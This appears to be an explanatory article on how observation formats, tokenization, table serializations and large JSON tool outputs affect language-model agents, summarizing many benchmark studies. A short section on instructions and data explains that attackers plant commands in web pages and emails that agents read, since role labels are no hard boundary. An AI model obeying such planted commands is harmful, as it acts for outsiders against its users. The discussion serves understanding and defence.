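# How Observation Formats Affect What Language-Model Agents Perceive and Obey

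## How an agent's observations reach the model

A language model is a program that takes in text, and in most current systems images too, and predicts what should follow. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop. It receives a description of its surroundings, chooses an action, and then receives a new description that includes the action's effects. These agents fill in web forms, write software and play games. An agent chooses each action using only its training and the description it receives, so the description's format matters a good deal. An agent can use the same facts better when they are written as a sentence than when they are given as a list of numbers, and some formats let an outsider insert text that the agent treats as an order.

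### The agent loop

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate web pages, formalizes the loop roughly as follows. At each step, the agent receives an observation o = f(s), where s is the current state of the world. It picks an action based on its instructions, the current observation, and the earlier observations and actions. The action moves the world into a new state, which produces a new observation. The cycle repeats until the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit (15 in the study's experiments).

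Suppose an agent looks after one room, with instructions to keep it below 26 °C. The state s is everything true of the room at 14:05, including the temperature in each corner, how far the door stands open, and whether someone is asleep on the sofa. The function f records only that the temperature is 28.01 °C, the door is open, and the time is 14:05. Two rooms that differ only in whether someone is asleep produce the same record, so the agent cannot tell them apart, however capable the model. Researchers call such a setting partially observable. In a puzzle where the observation o lists every piece on the board, o is effectively the same as s.

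A program still has to write out the record, and *State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate step. In the paper's experiments, the model's input consists of a fixed task manual, the observation and history in a chosen encoding, and a list of available actions. The model itself keeps no memory between steps, so the input has to contain everything about the current situation that the decision needs. Selecting the facts and writing them down can go wrong independently. For example, a thermometer that rounds to whole degrees loses information, while writing 28.01 °C as 0.2801, a fraction of 100 °C, preserves the information but may still make the agent's job harder.

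### From text, numbers and pictures to tokens

Before the model processes any text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's rule of thumb for ordinary English is that a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Capitalization and spacing can change the tokens, so `red`, `Red` and `red` with a space in front can all be different tokens, as can the room's `open` and `Open`.

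Tokenization handles numbers less well than words. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual tokenizers are designed to compress text. A tokenizer that compresses well does not necessarily preserve place value. Model developers have settled on two ways of splitting digits, which Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list by model family in *MoMaTune*. Qwen, Mistral and Gemma 4 give every digit its own token, so 0.2801 becomes six tokens: 0, the point, 2, 8, 0 and 1. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 put up to three digits in a token, so the same number becomes four tokens: 0, the point, 280 and 1.

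Changing the 2 to a 3 raises the reported temperature by ten degrees, while changing the final 1 to a 2 raises it by a hundredth of a degree. Under either scheme, each edit replaces exactly one token. Nothing in the tokens marks the first change as a thousand times larger, so the model has to learn that from its training data.

Lyu and colleagues tested how well models learn it. They took particle-physics records, edited either the first or the fourth significant digit of a value, and measured how far the edit moved the model's embedding of the record (a long vector that serves as an internal summary). Across seven open models, with 200 records each, the first-digit edit moved the embedding only 1.12 to 2.14 times as far as the fourth-digit edit. A ratio near 1 suggests that the model barely registers which digit changed, although, as Lyu and colleagues say, nobody should expect a ratio of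 1,000. The two splitting schemes scored about equally badly. Further training on such records, with the fields in shuffled order, raised one small model's ratio from 2.08 to 17.82 with no change of tokenizer, so the weakness seems to come more from the training data than from how the tokenizer splits numbers.

Language models are known for claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this error to tokenization, which splits the numbers into "9", "point", "11" and "9", "point", "9", and 11 is larger than 9. The splitting probably explains only part of the error, because the digit-by-digit models did so poorly in the other test.

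There is also some evidence that how the answer is split into tokens matters more than how the observation is split. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition, allowing the question and the answer to be tokenized differently. Models that wrote their answers digit by digit learned fast and reliably however the question was tokenized, while models that had to produce the whole answer as one token struggled. The question's tokenization still affected these single-token answers. Among the best five training runs of each kind, they were right 98.9% of the time when the question was split into single digits and 85.3% when each number in it was one token.

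To turn an image into tokens, software divides it into a grid of square patches, each of which counts as one token or slightly more. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models use patches of 28 × 28 pixels, so a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel photograph of the room takes 36 × 36 patches, or 1,296 tokens. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches for GPT-6 Astra and multiplies the count by 1.2, which gives 1,229 tokens for the same photograph. Google lets developers choose a budget of 280 to 2,240 tokens per image for Gemini 3, with a default of 1,120. Sound is also converted to tokens, at a rate of 32 per second according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*.

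Here is the room record in five versions, with approximate costs:

| Format | The record | Tokens, up to three digits each | Tokens, one digit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table row with its header (CSV) | `temp_c,door,time` then `28.01,open,14:05` | 16 | 20 |
| JSON | `{"temp_c": 28.01, "door": "open", "time": "14:05"}` | 23 | 27 |
| Sentence | At 14:05 the room is at 28.01 °C and its door is open. | 21 | 25 |
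| Bare vector | `[0.2801, 1, 0.5868]` | 15 | 19 |
| Picture | Photograph of the room, 1,000 × 1,000 pixels | 1,120 to 1,296 | 1,120 to 1,296 |

The vector writes an open door as 1 and the time as a fraction of the day. The text figures are hand counts under the two splitting rules, and a real tokenizer may differ by a few tokens, for example by merging a bracket with a quotation mark. Even so, the four-character rule clearly fails here. It predicts about 14 tokens for the sentence because it assumes ordinary words, not digits and colons. The vector omits every field name but saves only one token over the table row, since long decimals take many tokens. In a table of a thousand rows, the header would account for a tiny share of the tokens, while JSON would repeat its keys for every row.

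### Three classes of format, and source code

Structured data have fixed fields. The table row is structured because its third value is always the time. The vector is also structured, although only position tells its fields apart. JSON and HTML are semi-structured because keys or tags mark the pieces but the layout can vary. For example, one room's JSON may contain a `window` key that the next room's lacks. The sentence and the photograph are unstructured. They may contain all three facts, but nothing marks where one ends and the next begins.

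Source code fits none of these classes neatly. Its syntax is strict enough that a single missing bracket can stop a program from running, but a program has no fixed fields, and its comments and variable names are close to prose. Unlike a table row, code can also run. An agent might read the line `if temp_c > 26: close(door)` in a file, and a computer connected to the room could execute that line and shut the door.

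### Lost information and hard-to-use information

The photograph differs from the other four versions mainly in what it records, because a camera is a different f. It may show the sleeper on the sofa, whom the record left out, but it cannot show hundredths of a degree unless a thermometer's display is in the shot. The model may also not receive the time, because a phone usually stores it in the image file's metadata, which both OpenAI and Anthropic state their models do not receive or process. Resizing can remove more detail. Claude models older than version 4.7 receive a 3,840 × 2,160 photograph at 1,456 × 819, so digits 30 pixels tall on the thermometer shrink to about 11 pixels, less than half a patch.

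Once a fact is gone, rewriting cannot bring it back. The formal statement is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

X is the observation, Y is whatever the agent needs to determine, t is any rewriting of X, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The theorem covers only rewritings that use X alone. It does not cover a program that looks up the meaning of "1" in a manual and writes "open", because the manual adds information from outside X.

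Taken at face value, this suggests that formats with the same content should be equally good. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain why they need not be. Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. To such a reader an encrypted message and its plain text are equally informative, and to everyone else the encrypted one is close to worthless. Their alternative fixes a family V of predictors that the reader can actually use. Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V achieves when it guesses Y from X, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. Hᵥ(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for guessing with no observation. Usable information is the difference:

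Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y | ∅) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If V is smaller, processing can increase this quantity, as decryption does. This is consistent with the theorem because the rewriting "can only make existing information more usable" (*Data Checklist*, 2024).

As an invented example, suppose the room's door is open half the time, so a model with no observation faces one bit of uncertainty about it. Given the JSON, the model assigns 99% probability to the true answer, and 0.99 bits are usable. Given the vector, it assigns 70%, and only 0.49 bits are usable, although an observer who knew the code could read the door's state from either format. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), usable information can be negative for a single case, meaning the model would have done better to ignore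 the input.

A control test by Enomoto and colleagues suggests that the effect is large in practice. They gave agents 330 office tasks on a web platform and supplied each page's HTML either with its usual tags or as an indented outline. The open model gpt-oss-20b completed 27.6% of the tasks with tags and 14.8% with indentation. The larger gpt-oss-120b fell from 38.8% to 26.7%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 56.7% to 48.2%. Unless the conversion dropped something, both formats contained the same information, and the agents used it less well when it was indented. All three models date from 2025, and the gap may be smaller in newer ones.

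### Instructions and data in one sequence

An agent's input mixes text with very different levels of authority. For the room, it includes the developer's manual, the user's request to keep the room cool, the sensor record, and perhaps a field filled in by the last person to use the room: `"note": "Leave the door open."` The note could be a record of what somebody wanted or an instruction to the agent. A conventional secure program avoids this ambiguity by keeping code and data apart, but a language model has no equivalent separation. Gupta and Tembey (2026) describe in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* how the software joins all the sources into a single sequence of tokens, whatever their level of trust, and the same layers of the network process the whole sequence.

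Developers mark the parts of a model's input with delimiters and with labels such as "system", "user" and "tool". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. A label influences the model only to the extent that training has taught the model to respect it, and attackers exploit this weakness by planting commands in web pages and emails that an agent will read.

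*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and argues formally that models of this design cannot fully separate instructions from data. In support, it compares collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and finds that 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occur in the user messages, depending on the tokenizer. This overlap alone does little to show that models confuse instructions with data, since people also use the same words for orders and reports and mostly tell them apart from context. But it does rule out any filter that relies on vocabulary alone to recognize instructions.

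### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A test of two formats has to keep the content the same. The room's vector and JSON differ in content because only the JSON contains the words `temp_c` and `door`. A fair test would put a legend for the vector in the manual.

A comparison of formats also has to use the same model throughout. Wong and colleagues found that JSON-like encodings helped mainly the models with a strong grounding in code, so a ranking of formats from one model may not carry over to another. Comparing one format on one model with a second format on a different model is even less reliable, because the tokenizers may also differ. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that 69% compared models that tokenize digits differently without reporting the difference.

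*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) offers a good way to compare observation formats. The benchmark has 37 kinds of grid-world task and renders each state as a text grid, sentences, a dictionary, a picture and an array of numbers. Every agent faces the same random seeds, so no format benefits from an easier set of levels.

Length is the hardest property to equalize. In the web study by Enomoto and colleagues, HTML used an average of 56,653 tokens per step for one model, compared with 6,720 for the accessibility tree, a compact outline of the same page. The HTML also contained layout details that the outline lacked, so format, content and length all changed together. The photograph of the room uses about sixty times as many tokens as the sentence. Padding the sentence to match would add noise, so it is more practical to publish the token counts and, where possible, test a long and a short version of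 each format.

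## Tables written as Markdown, CSV, JSON or HTML

An agent that looks after a whole building receives many room records at once, usually as a table. A model's input is one-dimensional, so a program must first serialize the two-dimensional table, or write it out as a sequence of text, usually in Markdown, CSV, JSON or HTML. Studies since 2023 have each ranked a different format first, and the size of the gap between formats has depended heavily on the model.

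### The same table in four formats

Here are two rooms in CSV:

```
room,temp_c,door
A,28.01,open
B,21.50,shut
```

In Markdown:

```
| room | temp_c | door |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28.01 | open |
| B | 21.50 | shut |
```

In JSON:

```
[{"room": "A", "temp_c": 28.01, "door": "open"},
 {"room": "B", "temp_c": 21.50, "door": "shut"}]
```

And in HTML:

```
<table>
<tr><th>room</th><th>temp_c</th><th>door</th></tr>
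<tr><td>A</td><td>28.01</td><td>open</td></tr>
<tr><td>B</td><td>21.50</td><td>shut</td></tr>
</table>
```

CSV and Markdown include each column name once, while JSON repeats it in every row. HTML also has each name once but wraps every value in a pair of tags. The extra characters carry some information. In JSON, an unquoted 28.01 is a number, and HTML marks header cells with `th`, whereas the first line of a CSV file is a header only by convention. The repetition in JSON also keeps each value next to its name. In row 900 of a CSV file, the nearest mention of `temp_c` is thousands of tokens away, and the model has to work out the column from the commas.

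### Merged cells

Suppose the table now has two readings per room under a shared heading, and room B's sensor was off all day. HTML can express this with cells that span several rows or columns:

```
<table>
<tr><th rowspan="2">room</th><th colspan="2">temp_c</th></tr>
<tr><th>09:00</th><th>14:05</th></tr>
<tr><td>A</td><td>24.50</td><td>28.01</td></tr>
<tr><td>B</td><td colspan="2">sensor off</td></tr>
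</table>
```

CSV has no way to merge cells, and neither does standard Markdown. The closest CSV version leaves blanks:

```
room,temp_c,
,09:00,14:05
A,24.50,28.01
B,sensor off,
```

The blank at the end of the last line could mean that the sensor was still off at 14:05 or that nobody recorded a value. Writing "sensor off" twice removes the ambiguity, but a model that counts entries will then count two where the original had one. JSON can nest the two times in an object inside `temp_c`, a layout that software tools often return.

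Technical documents often contain tables with cells that span several columns. One satellite table in the mobile-network standards gives an altitude of 35,786 km in a cell that spans two columns and 600 km in a cell that spans four.

### Tables from mobile-network standards

That satellite table comes from 3GPP, the body that writes the specifications for mobile networks. In *TeleTables*, Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,220 tables from 13 of these specifications and stored each as HTML, JSON, Markdown and an image. More than a quarter of the tables have multi-level headers, and 38% have footnotes that qualify the values. Language models drafted 3,000 multiple-choice questions with five options each. Automatic checks and eight expert reviewers cut these to 817, from which the researchers drew the final 500.

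The study tested 20 open models. Without the table, no general-purpose model answered more than 40.6% of questions correctly, so high scores in the main test must come from reading the table rather than from memory. Seven of the models received the table in several formats. Each model answered every question 16 times, and its most frequent answer was scored.

| Model | HTML | JSON | Markdown | Image |
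|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.8% | 80.0% | 80.2% | – |
| Gemma 27B | 81.0% | 77.6% | 79.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 85.6% | 85.4% | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.4% | 91.0% | 90.2% | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% | – |
| Average tokens per table | 1,224 | 893 | 707 | 11,607 |

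HTML scored highest for five of the seven models, which Ezzakri and colleagues attribute to its explicit markup of how cells relate. But the margins are small. For Qwen3 32B, the lead of 1.6 points is only eight questions, and a 90% score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Using the same questions for every format removes some of that noise, but probably not enough to rank formats one or two points apart. The test may also slightly favour HTML. The researchers derived the JSON and Markdown from the HTML, so any conversion errors count against those two formats. The model that checked the harder questions saw the tables in HTML and JSON, and the researchers discarded any question it never answered correctly.

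The image results are much clearer. Gemma lost 27 points and Qwen2.5-VL lost 8 when they received only a picture of the table, which used more than nine times as many tokens as HTML. Adding the HTML to the picture restored their scores to 82.0% and 85.2%, about the same as with HTML alone.

Repeating the table in a second text format helped the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 57.4% with Markdown and 62.6% with JSON and Markdown together. The second copy contains the same values, so most of the gain presumably comes from making them easier for the model to use. For Qwen3 32B, the best combination added 0.6 points.

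The kind of question mattered far more than the format. Averaged over single attempts, Qwen3 32B scored 94.7% on direct lookups and 62.5% on questions that combined several criteria. Some errors had little to do with reading the table. When asked which index gives four layers, Qwen2.5-VL 72B correctly reported the range as 424 to 703, but then rejected the option 513 and chose 1022.

### Earlier results that ranked the formats differently

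Two older comparisons ranked other formats first. *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks* (Singha, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, which could handle only 4,097 tokens at a time, on simple questions about flat tables, such as which value is in a given row and column. Of the four formats in this section, JSON did best and Markdown worst, but Python code that builds the table beat all four at 79.8%.

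*TQA-Bench* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2024, uses questions that require combining several linked tables. It samples each database at four sizes, labelled 8K to 64K tokens. Its format test covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 700 four-option questions at each size. Markdown did best in most cases, and JSON usually did worst.

| Test | CSV | Markdown | JSON | HTML |
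|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, single flat tables | 75.8% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, linked tables at 16K | 36.9% | 50.9% | 33.7% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, linked tables at 16K | 43.0% | 47.1% | 36.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, linked tables at 16K | 38.7% | 43.0% | 32.3% | 38.6% |

Scores can't be compared across rows because the questions differ. Within a row, the gaps reach 10 to 17 points, several times those most models showed in TeleTables. As of late 2026, the models tested are old or small. At the 32K size, Llama with JSON scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing.

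LaTeX, the typesetting language of scientific papers, is a third candidate for the best table format. *RealHiTBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared formats on complex tables with GPT-4, and LaTeX beat HTML, Markdown and CSV.

### Repeated headers, length and training data

Singha and colleagues suggested that JSON did well because it repeats the headers, so the model can find what it needs nearby. Their tests with altered tables support this, at least for GPT-3. In one test, they renamed the columns `col_0`, `col_1` and so on, then asked which column contained a given value. Success rose by 25 points with JSON and fell by 36 with HTML. The model could copy the name next to the value in JSON, but in HTML it had to match the value's position to a header in the top row, and a meaningful header had probably helped it guess.

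JSON did worst on the long tables of TQA-Bench, where repeated headers should have helped most because the header row is far away. This suggests that repeating headers is not a general advantage. Even when the question asked for a single value, Qwen2.5 7B was right 86% of the time with Markdown and 61% with JSON at the 8K size.

Length explains little of this difference between formats. At the 8K size, the JSON version averaged 5,750 tokens, only slightly more than the Markdown version's 5,400. HTML took 10,500 and still beat JSON on all three models. Length matters mainly when a table no longer fits in the context window. Within GPT-3's limit, an HTML table could hold as few as half the rows of other formats. At the 64K size, some of the HTML databases exceeded 128,000 tokens, so Qiu and colleagues left HTML out. The tables in TeleTables are far below any such limit.

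There is better evidence that training data affects which formats a small model reads well, but the effect is hard to predict. Qwen2.5 7B and its Coder version have the same size and architecture but different training. The Coder version did better with CSV at all four database sizes, by 0.7 to 7 points. With JSON it did better at two sizes and worse at two, which is surprising given how common JSON is in code. Ezzakri and colleagues also cite training data to explain why the Llama models preferred Markdown, but that preference amounts to only one to three questions in their results, which is too small a difference to need explaining.

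### Tables graded by structure

Real tables vary in structure, so a format could score best only because a benchmark contains mostly simple tables. In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) addressed this by building 1,089 synthetic tables at six levels of complexity. The lowest level is a bare grid. Higher levels add a header row, merged cells, multi-level headers, stacked sections and, finally, several different tables in one.

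They also designed a new format, LTEM, which extends Markdown with two marks for merged cells. `<<` continues the cell to the left, and `^^` continues the cell above. The room table becomes:

```
| room | temp_c | << |
| ^^ | 09:00 | 14:05 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24.50 | 28.01 |
| B | sensor off | << |
```

Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 4,356 questions about the synthetic tables. They also answered questions about 515 real tables from HiTab, an older collection of tables with hierarchical headers. Kim and colleagues did not test JSON.

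| Format | Correct, synthetic tables | Tokens per synthetic table | Correct, HiTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTEM | 81.3% | 228 | 28.9% |
| HTML | 81.2% | 392 | 29.5% |
| Markdown | 81.0% | 217 | 28.5% |
| CSV | 80.8% | 149 | 26.6% |
| LaTeX | 77.7% | 227 | 29.2% |

On the synthetic tables, accuracy was within half a point across all formats except LaTeX. Merged cells and nested headers made tables harder. Accuracy with Markdown dropped from 84.5% on tables with a simple header to 73.5% on those with multi-level headers, and accuracy with LTEM dropped by the same amount. LTEM's advantage over Markdown was 0.2 to 0.5 points at every level of table complexity, including bare grids without merged cells.

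A format that cannot express merged cells does just as well on tables full of them, which may be partly due to how the researchers made the questions. They told GPT-5-mini, which wrote the questions, not to mention headers, merges or layout. They then kept a question only if two small models reached the same answer. Both steps probably excluded questions whose answers depend on how far a cell extends.

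LaTeX's poor score comes mostly from Qwen3-235B, which accounts for more than four fifths of the format's average deficit against LTEM. Based on the published counts of questions on which the two formats led to different outcomes, Qwen3-235B lost about 15 points with LaTeX, while each of the other four models lost roughly one point or less. On HiTab, LaTeX came second.

Much of CSV's 2.9-point deficit on HiTab seems to come from how the models wrote their answers, and less from whether they found the right cell. An answer counted as correct in the percentages above only if the whole answer matched after some tidying. On a looser measure that compares only the numbers in the answers, CSV scored 51.5% and HTML 51.9%.

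Scores by question type follow the pattern in TeleTables. They were between 51% and 53% in every format for questions that required adding up or averaging several cells, and above 91% for comparisons.

The LTEM results also bear on the training-data explanation, because the models cannot have seen much of a format that Kim and colleagues had only just invented. With a short guide in the prompt, they still read it as accurately as HTML. LTEM is close to Markdown, so this doesn't test a truly unfamiliar format, but it suggests that capable models need little practice to read a sensible layout.

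The results were different when models had to write tables. Three models reconstructed HiTab tables from descriptions, and their HTML scored 0.913 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.720 for LTEM, 0.618 for CSV and 0.549 for Markdown. Markdown and CSV can't represent the tables' merged cells. LaTeX can, but it still scored only 0.749, so the models' familiarity with HTML probably explains some of its lead.

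### Attention inside the model

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why formats converge. The study examined attention in 16 open models. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much weight each layer of a network gives to the other tokens in the input. Early layers spread their attention over the whole table, middle layers concentrate on the cells relevant to the question, and late layers strengthen those cells' contribution to the answer.

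To test whether this pattern matters, the researchers blocked attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking the last quarter did little harm to Llama models but a lot to Qwen models, so the division into phases fits some models better than others.

The early layers spread their attention more thinly over HTML than over Markdown, perhaps because the tags draw attention away from the values. In deeper layers the representations of the two formats grew more alike, and the final scores usually differed by only one or two points. One exception was Llama 3.1 8B with step-by-step reasoning, which scored 62.4% on Markdown and 58.4% on HTML. The evidence for convergence is two-dimensional plots of the representations, which can mislead, and the study did not cover CSV or JSON. Still, convergence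 is consistent with the small gaps that Kim and colleagues found.

### When a picture of the table helps

RealHiTBench supports the TeleTables finding that models score lower when tables are given as images rather than text. GPT-4o scored about 15 points higher with text than with images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 10. The gap was proportionally larger on long tables. On tables longer than 20,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 30.8 with text and 13.5 with images.

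Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *TABQAWORLD*. Their agent answers each question in several steps, editing the table and looking at it again after each one. On questions about Wikipedia tables, Qwen3-VL 8B was right 81.8% of the time with images, 72.2% with JSON and 71.2% with Markdown. With images, it also needed fewer steps, about 5.6 on average instead of 9. On two other datasets, its scores were 3 points and 1 point higher with images than with Markdown, within the reported error of about 3.5 points on each score.

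Kwok and colleagues argue that writing a table as text separates cells that are adjacent in a column. To illustrate this, they asked how many plants were in Algeria and plotted the model's attention, which focused more on the country column when the table was an image. This single example cannot show that better attention caused the higher scores. The disagreement with TeleTables could equally come from the newer model, the simpler tables or the repeated looks at the table. General weaknesses in reading images, such as difficulty with small print, would hurt performance more on a dense technical standard than on a short list of plants.

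### What remains in strong models

When a strong model reads a table that fits comfortably in its context, the choice between HTML, JSON and Markdown changes its score by perhaps one or two points. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B varied by that much in TeleTables. Qiu and colleagues tested newer models with Markdown only. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% to 97% at every database size, so a better format could add at most four points. GPT-5.1 fell from 87% to 74% as the databases grew from the 8K size to the 64K size, so sending fewer irrelevant rows would probably help it more than changing the format. The strongest models these studies compared directly across formats, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

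The difference in token count does not shrink as models improve. HTML took about 1.7 times as many tokens as Markdown in TeleTables and 2.6 times as many as CSV in the LTEM study, and an agent that keeps a table in its context processes the extra tokens again at every step. CSV or Markdown is usually the best choice for a flat table. HTML is worth the extra tokens when the agent has to write a table with merged cells, or when an answer depends on how many rows or columns a cell spans, though nobody has yet tested the second case well.

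Even a large model can do poorly with a particular format. Qwen3-235B, one of the larger open models of 2025, lost 15 points on LaTeX tables, while GPT-5 read them almost as well as tables in any other format. An average over models would not have predicted this, so testing the actual model on a few dozen questions is worthwhile before choosing a format.

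## Large JSON responses from software tools

Agents get much of their data by calling software tools, such as a hotel-booking service or a database. The tool response is usually JSON, often with lists nested inside objects inside other lists. It can run to tens of thousands of tokens even when the agent needs a single number. For responses that long, an agent builder has to decide whether the model should read the response itself or write a short program to search it.

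### Three kinds of question

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, compared the two approaches with 1,298 questions about real responses from six online services. The services covered hotels, hotel rooms, car rentals, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. Here is an invented hotel response, far shorter than the real ones:

```
{"data": {"hotels": [
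  {"name": "Alder", "price": "USD 95", "free_parking": 1, "rating": 8.1},
  {"name": "Birch", "price": "USD 120", "free_parking": 0, "rating": 8.9},
  {"name": "Cedar", "price": "USD 88", "free_parking": 1, "rating": 7.4},
  {"name": "Dune", "price": "USD 141", "free_parking": 1, "rating": 9.2}
]}}
```

An extraction question requires the model to find the value stored under one key. For example, the answer to "What is Birch's rating?" is 8.9. A filtering question requires it to find every entry that meets a condition, so the answer to "Which hotels have free parking?" is Alder, Cedar and Dune. An aggregation question requires it to combine several entries into a new value. To answer "What is the average price of the hotels with free parking?", the model must select those three hotels and average their prices of 95, 88 and 141 to get 108.

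A program for the aggregation question takes only a few lines:

```
def answer(r):
    prices = [int(h["price"].replace("USD ", ""))
              for h in r["data"]["hotels"] if h["free_parking"] == 1]
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

The model's program must account for prices being text that begins with "USD", or the addition fails. A correct program works equally well on four hotels or four thousand.

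### Length and position

Kate and colleagues tested 13 open models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. To isolate the effect of length, they merged records into responses of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens and had the models read them directly. Accuracy generally fell as the responses grew, by 7% for GPT-4o and 91% for Mistral Large.

They also moved the record containing the answer through positions 1 to 8 of the 80,000-token response. Models did better when the record came near the end. GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 5% across positions and Mistral Large's by 75%. A weak model might therefore find Dune's price and miss Alder's only because the service listed Alder first.

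Much of the difficulty comes from data the question doesn't need. In another test, the researchers kept only the fields that the correct program used, which shrank the average response from about 61,000 characters to 5,000. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. Perfect pruning isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing in advance which fields hold the answer, but even rough pruning should recover part of the gain.

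### Reading the data or writing a program

Kate and colleagues report that programs beat direct reading overall for 13 of the 15 models, but their published scores show this for 12 models without a schema and 14 with one. A schema describes a response's fields and the type of value each holds. The scores below are for four of the models, all with a schema. Each cell gives the score for direct reading first, then the score for a program.

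| Model | Extraction | Filtering | Aggregation | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5% / 79.7% | 41.9% / 60.7% | 45.1% / 84.6% | 64.4% / 75.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7% / 78.8% | 44.7% / 64.2% | 56.5% / 78.4% | 70.4% / 74.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.0% / 82.4% | 39.3% / 59.6% | 48.8% / 85.5% | 64.8% / 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31.6% / 86.4% | 0.0% / 67.5% | 55.9% / 96.6% | 28.0% / 83.2% |

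When given a schema, all 15 models did better on filtering and aggregation by writing a program than by reading the JSON directly. For extraction without a schema, 10 of the 15 did better by reading it directly.

GPT-4o's individual answers show the same trade-off. When it switched from reading the JSON directly to writing programs to process it, 40% of its aggregation answers went from wrong to right and 2% went from right to wrong. The figures were 26% and 8% for filtering, but 1% and 14% for extraction.

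To extract a value, a model only has to find the right key and copy what follows it, which most of these models did well. Filtering takes a separate judgement for every entry, and one mistake makes the whole list wrong. If a model judges each hotel correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a list of eight right 85% of the time and a list of 100 only 13% of the time. A program applies the same test to every entry and does the arithmetic exactly.

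A program can also make mistakes that a reader avoids, such as following the wrong path through the nested data or treating text as a number. The hotel-room service has three fields for a room's name, `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`, with different values in each, and a program that searches the wrong one finds nothing. The prompt's instruction to remove non-numeric characters from numbers before converting them to integers may have caused further errors. A model that followed it literally would turn a price of 95.50 into 9550.

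An agent could answer extraction questions by reading the JSON directly and write programs for everything else. If it sorted the questions perfectly, GPT-4o's scores in the table would combine to about 80%, five points better than programs alone. DeepSeek-V3, the best sorter in the study, identified the question type correctly 80% of the time, so sorting errors would lose some of those five points.

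### How much of the gap is scoring

GPT-OSS 120B scored exactly zero on filtering by reading, which is suspicious because it wrote correct filtering programs two thirds of the time. The main measure required an exact match, apart from details such as capitalization and list order, and no output could exceed 1,000 tokens. Models that write out their reasoning did badly under these rules. On about 500 questions whose correct answers averaged six characters, one DeepSeek model's responses averaged 1,044.

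Kate and colleagues also used a looser measure that accepts an answer if the correct one appears anywhere in the output. On that measure, and with a prompt to reason step by step, direct reading beat programs on filtering for 8 of the 15 models and on aggregation for 10. The looser measure favors direct reading too much, since a model that listed every hotel would pass a filtering question. Still, the advantage of programs seems to come partly from producing clean output, which matters when another tool needs the answer in a fixed form, and much less when a person will read it.

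The test was also less varied than its 1,298 questions make it seem. All of them come from 50 templates, and 352 of the 580 extraction questions involve a single hotel-room service.

### Adding a schema

When models wrote programs to process the response, supplying a schema raised the overall score of 14 of the 15 models, by up to 12.6 points, and left the other essentially unchanged. When models read the response directly, most scored slightly lower with the schema, and two lost more than 10 points. A model reading the response directly can already see its fields, so a schema mainly adds length.

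A schema can't fully replace the response, however. It might show that `price` is text but not that every price starts with "USD". Programs were most accurate when the model's input included the whole response as well. When the whole response didn't fit, a shortened version with one entry from each list worked better than the schema alone.

IBM has since built this approach into a software package. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that intercepts a long JSON response, has a model write a program to search it, and passes on only the result. The paper reports an average improvement of 16% over direct reading, but the figure comes from the data of Kate and colleagues and is not evidence about newer models.

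### Results from newer models

Kate and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. No study has repeated the full comparison on current models, though several 2026 studies cover parts of it.

*MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could predict which JSON documents in a small collection would match a filter for the MongoDB database. The collections averaged about eight documents, and the 300 filters were deliberately tricky. For example, `{"rating": {"$gt": null}}` looks like a request for hotels that have a rating, but MongoDB returns nothing. The researchers then gave each model a one-line statement of every relevant rule, or let it run the filter on the database.

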